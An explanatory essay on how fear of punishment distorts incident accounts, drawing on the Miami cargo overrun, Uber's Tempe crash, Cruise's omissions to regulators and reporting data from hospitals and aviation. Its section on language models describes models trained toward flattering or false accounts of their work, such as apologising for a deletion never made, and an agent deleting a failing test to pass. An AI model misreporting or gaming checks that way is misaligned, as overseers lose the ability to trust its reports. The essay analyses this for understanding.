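# How blame and legal risk distort accounts of incidents, in human operators and in language models

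## Why investigators need accounts that can harm those who give them

An incident account is what a person involved in an accident, near miss or other failure says about what happened and why. Investigators in aviation, medicine and industry depend on these accounts because instruments and documents seldom show what people noticed or intended. But people may lose a job or licence, or be sued or prosecuted, because of the accounts they give, and that risk can change what they say. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do work for people and then report on how it went. Courts cannot punish a model, but its training can also make its reports less truthful.

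### What the recorders left out at Miami

On 6 September 2026 a Boeing 767 carrying packages for Amazon ran off the end of a runway at Miami International Airport and hit a van and a car. Five people died, all of them in the van, according to the Associated Press' *Federal report says pilots weren't warned about wind* (2026). The two pilots, who had first flown together earlier that day, survived with minor injuries and so can explain the decisions they made.

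Investigators already know a good deal about the last two minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered more than two hours of cockpit audio and about 54 hours of flight data. According to the timeline on the NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026), one pilot cautioned about 70 seconds before touchdown that they were too fast. He kept commenting on the speed, and the other pilot gave no consistent reply. Automated voices called out the sink rate and the terrain. The aircraft touched down at 158 knots, roughly 180 mph, and the crew braked seven seconds later. Eight seconds after braking, they released the brakes and advanced the throttles to a setting consistent with a go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. Four seconds later, the throttles were back at idle and the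 brakes were on.

The agency's preliminary report of 1 October added distances, summarised in *NTSB: Amazon Crew Not Given Wind Information* (Ryan, 2026). The plane touched down about 3,750 feet past the start of the runway. About 930 feet remained when the throttles went up, and about 415 feet when braking resumed. The first officer had warned about the speed. *Amazon Air cargo plane flew past nearly half of Miami runway* (Skores and Muntean, 2026) attributes the late attempt to abort to the captain.

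The captain's reasoning is missing from the record. He may have heard the warnings and judged the speed manageable, been so intent on landing that he hardly took them in, or answered with a nod, which no microphone picks up. The recording would sound much the same in each case. Outsiders have had to guess. Experts quoted in WNYC's *A pilot of the Amazon cargo plane in Miami crash* (2026) questioned how well the pilots worked together. Pablo Rojas, interviewed in Kelly's *Officials discuss pilot's actions, words during moments before fatal cargo plane crash* (2026), took the reversals after touchdown for hesitation. He may be right, but two pilots, one trying to stop and the other trying to fly, could have moved the controls in the same order.

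Chihoon Shin, the investigator in charge, told reporters that crew interviews would "help fill in some of the blanks" (Rosenblatt, *Amazon 767 Didn't Take Usual Steps To Slow Before Miami Crash*). He particularly wanted to know how the pilots had been handling the controls. The NTSB has since interviewed both pilots but has not named a cause.

Like the pilots, the controller who cleared this flight to land has something to explain. Thunderstorms were moving through the area, and the wind was gusting from behind the landing aircraft. Federal rules require controllers to state the wind when they clear an aircraft to land with a tailwind. This controller did not, although the tower had given the wind to another aircraft, on a different frequency, four minutes before. The omission is on record, but only the controller can say whether they forgot, were busy, or assumed that the crew already knew.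 John Goglia, a former NTSB member, told the Associated Press that the omission was significant but would not have caused a crash by itself.

An accident four months earlier shows more clearly what an account can add. In May 2026 a United Airlines jet coming in to Newark crossed the New Jersey Turnpike 19 feet above the ground. According to NPR's *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low in Newark* (2026), the first officer recalled telling the captain that he was slow, and then that he was still slow and a little low. NPR also reported that the captain said he had heard a call about the airspeed and had felt the aircraft was in a safe position to land. A voice recording can confirm the words, but investigators need the captain's account to learn that he believed the approach was safe, and the remedy depends on that belief. If pilots fail to hear warnings, an airline might change how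 first officers give them, but if pilots hear the warnings and still think the approach is fine, the airline has to change how they judge an approach.

### Four proceedings and one set of witnesses

A pilot has reasons to be careful when an investigator asks for that kind of answer. A bystander at Miami said that one of the pilots, shaking and injured, told him "My career is over" before borrowing a phone to call his wife. AVweb's *NTSB Data: Go-Around Thrust After Miami 767 Touchdown* relayed the remark from a CBS interview, and CBS could not establish which pilot had made it. The remark is a bystander's recollection of a man in shock and is not evidence of what either pilot later told the NTSB, but it does suggest how soon the personal consequences come to mind.

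The widow of the van's driver filed a wrongful death suit on Wednesday 9 September, the day for which the NTSB had scheduled the interviews. The defendants include Amazon, the cargo airline 21 Air and the two pilots, according to WLRN's *Widow of man killed in Miami cargo plane crash files lawsuit* (2026).

A serious accident can lead to four different proceedings. A safety investigation aims to establish what happened and prevent it from happening again. In disciplinary proceedings, an employer or licensing authority decides whether someone keeps a job or licence. In a civil suit, a court decides who must pay for the harm. A criminal inquiry examines whether anyone committed an offence. Suppose a pilot says, "I heard the warning and carried on." A safety investigator would treat this as a lead about how crews communicate and ask more questions. An airline might treat it as grounds for dismissal,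 a plaintiff's lawyer as evidence of negligence, and a prosecutor as a possible sign of recklessness. Any account the pilot gives them comes from the same memory, and the pilot cannot be sure who will read it.

Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigation issued by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The NTSB works on the same basis. But the parties it lists for its Miami investigation include the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses the pilots, and 21 Air, which employs them, as well as the pilots' and controllers' unions. There are good reasons to include them, since an airline knows its own procedures better than any outsider. However, this means that bodies that could punish the pilots take part in the process meant to get candid accounts from them.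 Some legal systems protect what a witness tells safety investigators (a privileged statement), and some employers promise not to punish honest mistakes (a just culture).

Countries differ most over criminal inquiries. Hassan Shahidi heads the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that promotes aviation safety. He told Skores, in *Can pilots be criminally charged after a plane crash?*, that other countries automatically run a criminal investigation alongside the safety one, even after minor incidents, and that the United States does not. Many countries do work this way, though not all. American prosecutors can still bring charges, but they need something like gross negligence or disregard for human life, and analysts thought charges against the Miami pilots were unlikely.

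Stuart Lau gave examples of the double track in a March 2025 column for AIN, an aviation news publisher. When an airliner and a coast guard aircraft collided at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, prosecutors opened their own investigation while the wreck was still smouldering. After a business jet crashed in Russia in 2007, the prosecutor's office began a criminal inquiry as "routine practice". His longest case began in 2006, when a business jet and a Boeing 737 collided over the Amazon, killing all 154 people on the 737. The Brazilian authorities held the jet's two American pilots for 71 days and charged them and two controllers with involuntary manslaughter. The proceedings against the pilots lasted about 18 years, with several rounds of charges, sentencing and appeals, until a judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the time limit had expired.

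Lau argues against such prosecutions and chose his cases accordingly. His only overall figure is 57 prosecutions of aviation professionals worldwide between 1956 and 2009, about one a year. That suggests a pilot who makes a mistake runs little risk of prison, though the count leaves out inquiries that ended without a prosecution, as well as all lawsuits and dismissals. Witnesses also don't judge their own risk by the average, because people who have just survived a fatal crash know that theirs is exactly the sort of case a prosecutor would look at. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that prosecuting honest mistakes has a chilling effect, meaning that fear of punishment reduces reporting or candour. It makes an exception for wilful misconduct and egregious recklessness.

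### Silence, slanting and false admission

An account can be wrong because the person giving it misremembers, and no policy on punishment will fix that. Incentives distort accounts in three other ways.

What happened at Miami could not have gone unreported, because the aircraft came to rest beyond the airport fence, but most of the events that come before accidents can. In an unstable approach, for example, the aircraft's speed, descent rate, flight path or configuration is not as it should be, and the crew should go around. If they land anyway and stop in time, the passengers notice nothing, and the airline may never learn why the crew continued unless one of the pilots reports it. Silence therefore does the most harm before anyone has been hurt, when the airline could still learn about the problem without an accident.

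Other witnesses do give an account but omit or slant facts, which they can do without saying anything false. After a crash like the one at Miami, a pilot could truthfully dwell on the wind report that never came and pass quickly over the warnings about speed. An investigator who had only that account would examine air traffic control closely and learn little about the cockpit. Recordings limit this because a witness has less room to slant his account if he expects them to contradict it. AVweb reported that the NTSB wanted to interview the Miami pilots before it released a readout of the voice recorder. One reason may be that a witness who has not seen the readout cannot fit his story to it.

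The remaining possibility is a false admission, in which someone accepts blame for a fault they did not commit or one that was not the real cause. A tired technician may agree that he skipped a step, because his supervisor seems sure of it and he wants the interview to end. A captain may sincerely say "I misjudged it" when the larger cause was a training programme that never covered the situation. False admissions are easy to overlook because they sound candid. They can also do more damage than silence, because an investigator who would keep looking if there were a gap in the record may stop after hearing a confession.

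Fear of punishment mostly leads people to stay silent or slant their accounts. Both are self-protective distortions, because they reduce the harm an account can do to the person who gives it. A false admission normally increases that harm, so it needs some other motive, such as pressure from a questioner, loyalty to a colleague or guilt. But an admission can also be self-protective, as when someone admits to a small lapse to draw attention away from a large one.

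### Accounts from a language model

A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a text, one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more probable. After this training, the model can continue almost any document, but it behaves erratically as an assistant.

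Developers then use preference training, which moves the model toward answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, called a reward model, that gives every answer a number, r. They fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the raters' choice:

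P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and will choose an answer that leads by 2 points about 88% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as tests on code.

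The scores are only as accurate as the rater or check that produces them. Suppose a user complains that the model deleted a paragraph from an essay, when the paragraph was never in the file. A rater who does not open the file may find an apology for the deletion more gracious than an answer pointing out that the paragraph was never there. If enough raters choose the apology, training will make such apologies more common.

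Accounts matter more once a model can act. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes, such as editing a file or searching the web. The software adds each result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. This can go on for hours. At the end, the agent writes a message to whoever set the task, who may be too busy to read anything else.

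The software can log every command, much as a flight recorder logs throttle settings, but neither log records the reasons for an action. The software's log may show that the agent deleted a failing test, but not whether it had misread its instructions, run into a software fault, or found a shortcut to a passing grade. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, which helps, but that reasoning may not be what produced the action. So people ask the model. Asking takes little effort, the model usually has the record of its own work in the text before it, and a good answer can identify the instruction that caused the trouble. But the answer is generated like any other text, by a model that preference training has shaped.

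A model can give a distorted account without being afraid. A pilot considers what may follow from his words, such as a hearing, a lawsuit or the end of his career. The pressure on a model came earlier, when training adjusted its internal numbers toward the kinds of answer that raters scored highly, and those adjustments remain after training ends. A frightened witness tends to play down his own blame, but a model tends toward whatever earned high scores, which could be an apology in one setting and a report of success in another.

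## How the risk of punishment changes what an operator says

The risk of punishment can affect an operator's account at several points before an investigator reads it. The operator decides whether to give an account, what to include and how to word it. A lawyer may advise on it, and colleagues may compare memories.

### When reporting pays

Often only the people involved know that something went wrong. According to *Is Criminalization Bad For Safety?*, a chapter in Sidney Dekker's book *Just Culture*, many practitioners admit that they file a report only when someone else might disclose the incident. An air traffic controller, for example, may report a close call because he thinks the pilot will.

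A simple rule makes sense of this habit. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and few people would work it out consciously. Let C be the cost of reporting a mistake, such as a reprimand or a lost job. Let B be the benefit to the person who reports, such as a clear conscience or the repair of a hazard they would meet again. Let D be the cost of staying silent and being found out, and p the chance of that happening. A person then reports when

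C − B < p × D

Suppose an operator who reports an incident loses 10 and gains 1, while one who stays silent loses 30 if found out. The net loss from reporting is 9, and the expected loss from silence is 30 times the chance of discovery, so reporting is the better choice once that chance exceeds 30%. If a protection scheme cuts the loss from reporting to 2, the net loss falls to 1 and the threshold falls to about 3%.

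| Situation | C | B | D | Reporting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 30 | 30% |
| Protection for people who report | 2 | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Heavier penalty for hiding a mistake | 10 | 1 | 60 | 15% |
| Heavier penalty for the mistake itself | 20 | 1 | 40 | 48% |
| Admission costs nearly as much as discovery | 28 | 1 | 30 | 90% |

Heavier punishment for mistakes makes reporting less likely when operators who report are certain to be punished, because those who stay silent face the same added punishment only if they are caught. This may be part of why reports fell after Dutch prosecutors charged controllers at Schiphol airport. Punishing concealment makes reporting more likely, although it also gives anyone who has already kept quiet more reason to stay quiet.

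Under this rule, colleagues can also end up staying silent together without discussing it. A controller's chance of being found out depends largely on whether the pilot reports, and the pilot's chance depends on whether the controller does. If each expects the other to report, both will report, but if each expects the other to stay silent, neither has much to fear from doing the same.

Uber fired Adam Caplinger after he reported himself for breaking its ban on phones. He was one of the operators it employed to sit in self-driving test cars and take over when the software failed. According to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), he reported taking a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car. Managers then watched the video from his car and saw him still typing as it drove on, which he did not remember doing. They told him they had to set an example. Managers at Uber's Arizona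 site seldom checked such footage, so an operator there who kept quiet had a good chance of escaping notice. According to Uber's own records, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and fired nine.

### Omissions, wording and sincere excuses

When an incident is too public to hide, a driver can still leave out that they were using a phone, choose a softer verb, or start with the other person's error. Some of this is deliberate concealment, which means withholding a fact they know matters. Some of it is self-serving attribution, the tendency to credit oneself for successes and sincerely blame circumstances for failures. Both can produce the same written account. A driver who writes "She came out of nowhere" may be lying about a pedestrian they saw in good time, or may have looked up too late and be honestly reporting what they saw.

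Psychologists have measured sincere self-serving bias many times. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis et al., 2004) pooled 266 studies of how people explain good and bad events. People attributed good events to their own lasting qualities more than they did bad events, by an average of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The gap was larger in American samples (1.05) than in Asian ones (0.30). Few of these studies concern anything like a fatal accident, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in a crash investigation.

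*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, describes an experiment in which pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit. A motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before bargaining, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs predicted more than the defendants, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. 28% of pairs failed to settle when students learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

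Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how the students read the evidence. Deliberate slanting does not explain the results well. Students were paid for accurate private guesses, so they gained nothing by shading them, and a student who simply wanted to argue hard could have done so whether they learned their role before or after reading the file. If knowing their side did change how they read the evidence, a promise not to punish will draw out facts that a witness is knowingly holding back, but it will do much less about an excuse the witness believes.

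### The advice to say nothing

A lawyer works for the client, who may gain little when an investigator finds the cause of a crash. The lawyer also can't be sure that a frank statement will stay out of court, so the safe advice is to say nothing.

Sofia Michaelides-Mateou, a law professor in Cyprus, and Andreas Mateou, an airline captain, reviewed past prosecutions and surveyed pilots and controllers for a doctoral study that they presented at an aviation safety seminar in Nicosia. FlightGlobal reported that respondents almost unanimously thought the threat of prosecution harmed safety, and that only a very small minority saw it as an incentive to avoid errors. The study found that pilots and controllers instinctively want to share information that could prevent the next mishap, but withhold it because their own words may incriminate them and their lawyers tell them to use their right to silence.

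Mateou said that courts around the world increasingly accept raw material from technical investigations, including cockpit voice recordings, as evidence at trial. This contravenes Annex 13. Michaelides-Mateou explained that lawyers therefore now advise pilots and controllers to stay silent with technical investigators as well as with the police. If a prosecutor can obtain whatever the investigator collects, a pilot who refuses to talk to the prosecutor has little reason to talk to the investigator.

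Pilots and controllers have an interest in fewer prosecutions, so their near-unanimous opinion is weak evidence that prosecution harms safety. The finding about legal advice is easier to accept, because a careful defence lawyer would give that advice. Pilots' unions also commonly tell members to call a representative before making any statement. The delay gives a shaken crew time to recover, but also time to settle on a version of events.

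### The operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and her job was to watch the road. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

At first Vasquez talked freely. She told the emergency dispatcher that the cyclist had "shot out in the street". According to Wired, an officer read Vasquez her rights and told her there was a "hypothetical possibility that it could go criminal", but that he did not expect it to. She kept talking. By the end of the next day the police had a warrant for her phones that listed vehicular manslaughter as the crime under investigation.

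Two nights after the crash, when officers came for the phones, Vasquez said her lawyer did not want her to answer questions. She also told them she had had only her work phone in the car, but eventually handed over a personal one too. In mid-April, NTSB investigators interviewed her for three hours. Uber was paying her lawyer, and its own attorney was also in the room. The company's interests differed from hers. Three days after the crash, its representatives had told police and federal investigators that the software detected Herzberg and did nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. There is no evidence that the attorney's presence changed her answers, but the setting made it awkward to criticise Uber or admit to breaking its rules.

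According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said in that interview that she had been monitoring the car's own display and that neither phone was in use until she called for help. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), presents her statements alongside the phone and vehicle records. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers gave a different version when she appeared in court that year.

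| | Vasquez to investigators, 2018 | Her lawyers, 2023 | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal phone | In her purse, not in use | On the passenger seat, playing a television show | Her account streamed a show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. |
| Work phone | On the passenger seat, not in use | On her right knee, showing a staff messaging program | No calls or texts in the minutes before the crash |
| Her attention | On the car's tablet | On the work phone | Eyes toward the bottom of the centre console; last touch of the tablet about 19 minutes earlier |

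The streaming record contradicts her statement that neither phone was in use, and the tablet's log contradicts her statement that she was interacting with the tablet moments before the crash. She could have been reading the tablet without touching it, so the log doesn't show where she was looking. But the camera inside the car recorded her looking down toward the bottom of the console, where the NTSB concluded she had put her personal phone at the start of the trip.

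None of this proves that she lied. A streaming record shows that a program was playing, not that she was watching it, and shock can distort a person's memory of where things were. However, the errors in her 2018 account all favoured her, since they made a banned activity look like part of her job. Her lawyers' version also put both phones in different places from those she first described. It is reasonable to suspect concealment, but no court has ruled on it. Prosecutors originally charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. A plea bargain is also a statement that someone makes to avoid a worse outcome, and hers did not settle which phone she was looking at.

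If she did conceal her phone use, the timing looks odd, because the police had already held both phones for weeks and discovery was fairly likely. But for someone under investigation for manslaughter, admitting it might do nearly as much harm as being caught. This matches the last case in the table of invented numbers, where reporting is not the better choice until discovery is 90% likely. The police did not receive the streaming service's records until late May.

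She was probably sincere, however, in what she told the dispatcher, though she was wrong about the cause. She had looked up about one second before impact, and to someone who looks up that late, a pedestrian does seem to shoot out into the street. The NTSB found that her view had been clear for at least 5.6 seconds before the crash.

The investigators could reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash without a candid account from the operator, because the car had recorded them. They named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing causes. They also faulted the company for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that almost always works. Her account could have helped explain that complacency, because a camera cannot record when a person begins to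 trust a machine too much, or what might have kept her attention on the road.

Caplinger and Flavio Beltran, another operator whom Uber fired for taking a photo, told Wired that they would never have done it with a second person in the car. Uber had cut its crews from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Both men had already lost their jobs when they spoke, so an admission could no longer get them fired, which is a reason to believe them. But blaming the company for leaving them alone in the car is also the kind of explanation that self-serving attribution produces. It may still be right, and five days before the crash a manager at Uber had urged executives to restore the second operator.

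### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, also had an accident on camera. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told the authorities. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. According to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, an engineer posted a message at 3:45 a.m. that the car seemed to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. Crisis managers discussed this at 6:00 and senior leaders at 6:45. By then, staff also had a 45-second video that showed it.

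Most of the early news coverage had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first impact, and Cruise's leaders were intent on correcting that. They decided not to change the company's public statement. One employee described their mood as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the pedestrian, though senior members of the team already knew that it had moved again.

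Staff planned to be more open with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They chose the full video because they did not want to be accused of "hiding the ball". According to notes from the preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the plan was to show the video without explaining it and wait for questions. During the call the video froze and went blank, and at one point the engineer showing it paused it after the first impact and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video less than three hours later.

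That same afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which was due within a day of the crash. The form asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the draft and sent it to two lawyers and the communications director. Both lawyers knew that the car had moved again. The reviewers changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, and no one discussed whether to add the dragging. A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly about the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", referring only to her medical condition, but he took it to mean that nothing had changed and filed the same narrative again. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for it.

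The meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars, went much like the first one with NHTSA. An executive later wrote to colleagues that she recalled a brief exchange about the dragging and asked, "does everyone remember that the same as me". The engineer who had played the video replied that he did, but another participant said he remembered the DMV's version. Notes from the meeting indicate that nobody discussed the dragging. The executive may have been honestly checking her memory, but her seniority encouraged colleagues to agree, and once people have settled on a shared memory, their accounts are no longer independent evidence. Some employees told the law firm, mostly at second hand, that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

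City officials had seen the video without technical trouble and asked about the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Two federal penalties followed. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million over the one-day and ten-day reports. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both. Cruise then reviewed its other crash reports and found four more that needed further details about the software or the incident, all from low-speed crashes without severe injury.

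The criminal case went further because the charge included intent. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

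Quinn Emanuel had concluded in January that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude, and argued that people trying to hide the dragging would probably not have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Its argument about the video is still good, and the U.S. Attorney's Office also accepts that staff tried to show the footage and then sent it. The company's later admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cruise made it to settle a prosecution and no court tested the evidence of intent.

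Cruise indisputably left facts out, but its reasons have to be inferred and may differ by audience. The messages document a decision to withhold facts from the press. With the regulators, the evidence better fits a company that hoped to avoid raising the worst fact itself than one that planned to hide it. Self-serving attribution probably contributed, since Cruise's leaders were right that another driver had caused the first collision, and that made it easier to treat what their own car did next as a detail. The chief executive reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, when its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

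## How much reporting falls when people are punished

Vasquez's phone use and Cruise's omissions came to light because cars, phones and office software had kept records. Most incidents that people keep to themselves leave no such trace, so nobody can count them directly. Researchers usually have to work from the number of reports, which depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share that people report × share that the authority counts

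Suppose the nurses in one hospital make 40 drug errors in a year and report 30 of them, while the nurses in another make 100 and report 10. The second hospital has a third as many reports and two and a half times as many errors. If its managers start punishing mistakes and reports fall to 5, the managers may well believe the hospital is getting safer.

In *Aviation Safety*, Moore (1987) explained to Congress how US regulators made a similar mistake with near midair collisions in the 1980s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a report whenever a pilot believed a near miss had occurred, whatever the distance between the aircraft. After a strike in 1981, the government fired three quarters of the country's air traffic controllers, and the FAA then often cited a falling number of near-miss reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the raw reports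 and found that many had never entered the database. The agency had been logging reports only after investigating them, and some never reached its headquarters. The FAA raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. The first counts had missed 40% and 49% of the reports, and the number had actually been rising since the strike.

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe, has had trouble telling changes in safety from changes in reporting. According to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol most concerned about lack of reporting culture in some member states*, reports of runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway when it should not be) rose from 55 in 1999 to 543 in 2004. Eurocontrol said the number that carried a real risk was falling over the same period, so better reporting probably explains most of the rise. In 2013 the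 total number of reported incidents fell by 17% after growing since 2004. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the reviewers admitted they could not tell whether flying had become safer or people were reporting less. They wanted more automatic monitoring, which would detect incidents whether or not anyone reported them.

Without such monitoring, any figure for the share of incidents that people report is a guess. Paul Wilson, a senior Eurocontrol official, told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported. If he is right, controllers report fewer than one in eleven incidents, and most would still go unreported even if the number of reports doubled.

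### Eight hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained medical investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Edmondson also surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their unit, and 159 (55%) responded.

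The units with better-rated nurse managers had more detected errors. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Edmondson concluded that staff in these units were more willing to reveal their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking was close to the ranking by error rate, except for one unit. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish staff for mistakes. Under the most authoritarian manager, a nurse whose error had harmed a patient described feeling "on trial".

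The way each error came to light also supports Edmondson's explanation. For errors known only because staff volunteered them, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. For errors that chart review also picked up, it was 0.31, too weak to rule out chance. Chart review depends much less on whether staff are willing to talk, so openness would produce roughly this pattern. When drugs caused harm without any human error, staff had nothing to hide, and the harm showed no link with leadership.

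Eight units make a very small sample, though, and chance could easily produce a gap between 0.79 and 0.31. Answers to the question closest to punishment, whether the unit held mistakes against people, had a correlation of only 0.44 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so nobody knows which units were safer. Her study is a good reason not to treat a high count as proof of bad care, but it is weaker evidence that punishment, rather than poor leadership in general, keeps errors hidden.

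### The Schiphol prosecution

Comparing reporting before and after a punishment can come closer to isolating its effect, because the same people are working in the same place. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines 767 was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a tug pulling a 747 across the runway and abandoned the take-off. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court eventually found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them.

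Reports from controllers then fell by 50%, according to a Eurocontrol figure that Moxon relayed in *Flight International*. Eric Kroese, head of the Dutch air traffic control organisation, said his organisation was still suffering from the effects. It was well placed to know because it received the reports, but it also employed the controllers, and Eurocontrol offered the figure while arguing for laws to protect controllers from prosecution. The figure came without the number of reports or the dates compared, so a reader cannot tell whether the drop lasted beyond a few months.

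Reporting probably fell. Actual incidents at a busy airport are unlikely to have halved that quickly, and an earlier Dutch paper (Brüggen, 2003) also described a significant drop. The size of the drop is much less certain. If reporting fell by close to half even though no sentence was imposed, that suggests an investigation and a trial may be enough to deter people from reporting.

The first hypothesis tested in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code, and safety reporting* (Houtman, 2009) was that the start of a judicial investigation leads to fewer reports, whether or not a prosecution follows. Houtman, who had worked for the Dutch aviation police for some 20 years before joining the country's air traffic control organisation, drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, covering pilots, controllers, police, prosecutors, judges, insurers and others. He also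 studied 165 reports that the Dutch accident investigation board had published between 1958 and 2002.

Houtman concluded that more forceful use of the criminal law was associated with less willingness to report, though only "in some fields". His evidence is qualitative. The interviews show what people said about their willingness, and he used the accident reports mainly to trace changes in the law and in attitudes to punishment, so the thesis cannot confirm that reports fell by half or by any other amount. He also sought out people who had been through a judicial investigation, whose experience is the most relevant but not typical. He worked for the organisation whose controllers had stood trial, which gave him a reason to sympathise with them, but he had spent much longer in the police and rejected immunity from prosecution as a solution.

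He found that operators were willing to talk after an accident, even to the point of incriminating themselves, without first seeing a lawyer. They became guarded only later, which complicates the usual account of fear. During his research he described an imaginary midair collision to a 28-year-old pilot, who said she would tell the police honestly that she had not seen the other aircraft. She was appalled to learn from him that this answer could lead to her arrest for involuntary manslaughter.

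People like her are candid partly because they do not know the risk. A publicised prosecution could therefore reduce reporting far beyond the people involved, because others would learn of the risk. A country with few prosecutions could also have good reporting without any formal protection until its first well-known case.

### Denmark before and after its law

In Denmark, reporting fell and later rose again as the protection for people who reported changed. Christensen (2007), director of quality and analysis at the Danish civil aviation authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that the country's freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. He attributes the fall to publicity and doesn't mention a prosecution, so it is evidence about exposure more than about punishment.

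In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to prohibit the authorities from disclosing reports and from prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. The new system began in August of that year. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information, gives figures for what happened next among controllers. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, gives figures for the whole system.

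| Reports counted | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers, per year | 15 | 980 | about 65 times as many |
| Controllers' reports of lost separation, per year | 15 | 40 to 50 | about three times as many |
| Reports of incidents in flight operations | no count given | about 2,500 in 2002 | up by more than 75% |

The first row shows a very large rise in reports, but it is the least informative. Aircraft lose separation when they come closer to each other than the rules allow. In the year before the law, all 15 of the controllers' reports seem to have been about this. In the first year of the new system, only about one report in twenty was about lost separation, so more than 900 of the 980 concerned things that controllers had not previously reported. Those reports are valuable to a safety department, but the new system also asked for reports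 on a wider range of events. The threefold rise in reports of lost separation is a fairer measure because it compares the same kind of event.

The 75% rise needs a different correction because it started from a low base. If reports in 1996 are set at 100, they had fallen to 50 by 1998, and a 75% rise from there gives about 88. The law may therefore have restored most of the reporting lost because of the 1997 disclosure. But Denmark's published figures do not cover 1999 and 2000, and the figures for the fall and the rise may cover slightly different sets of reports.

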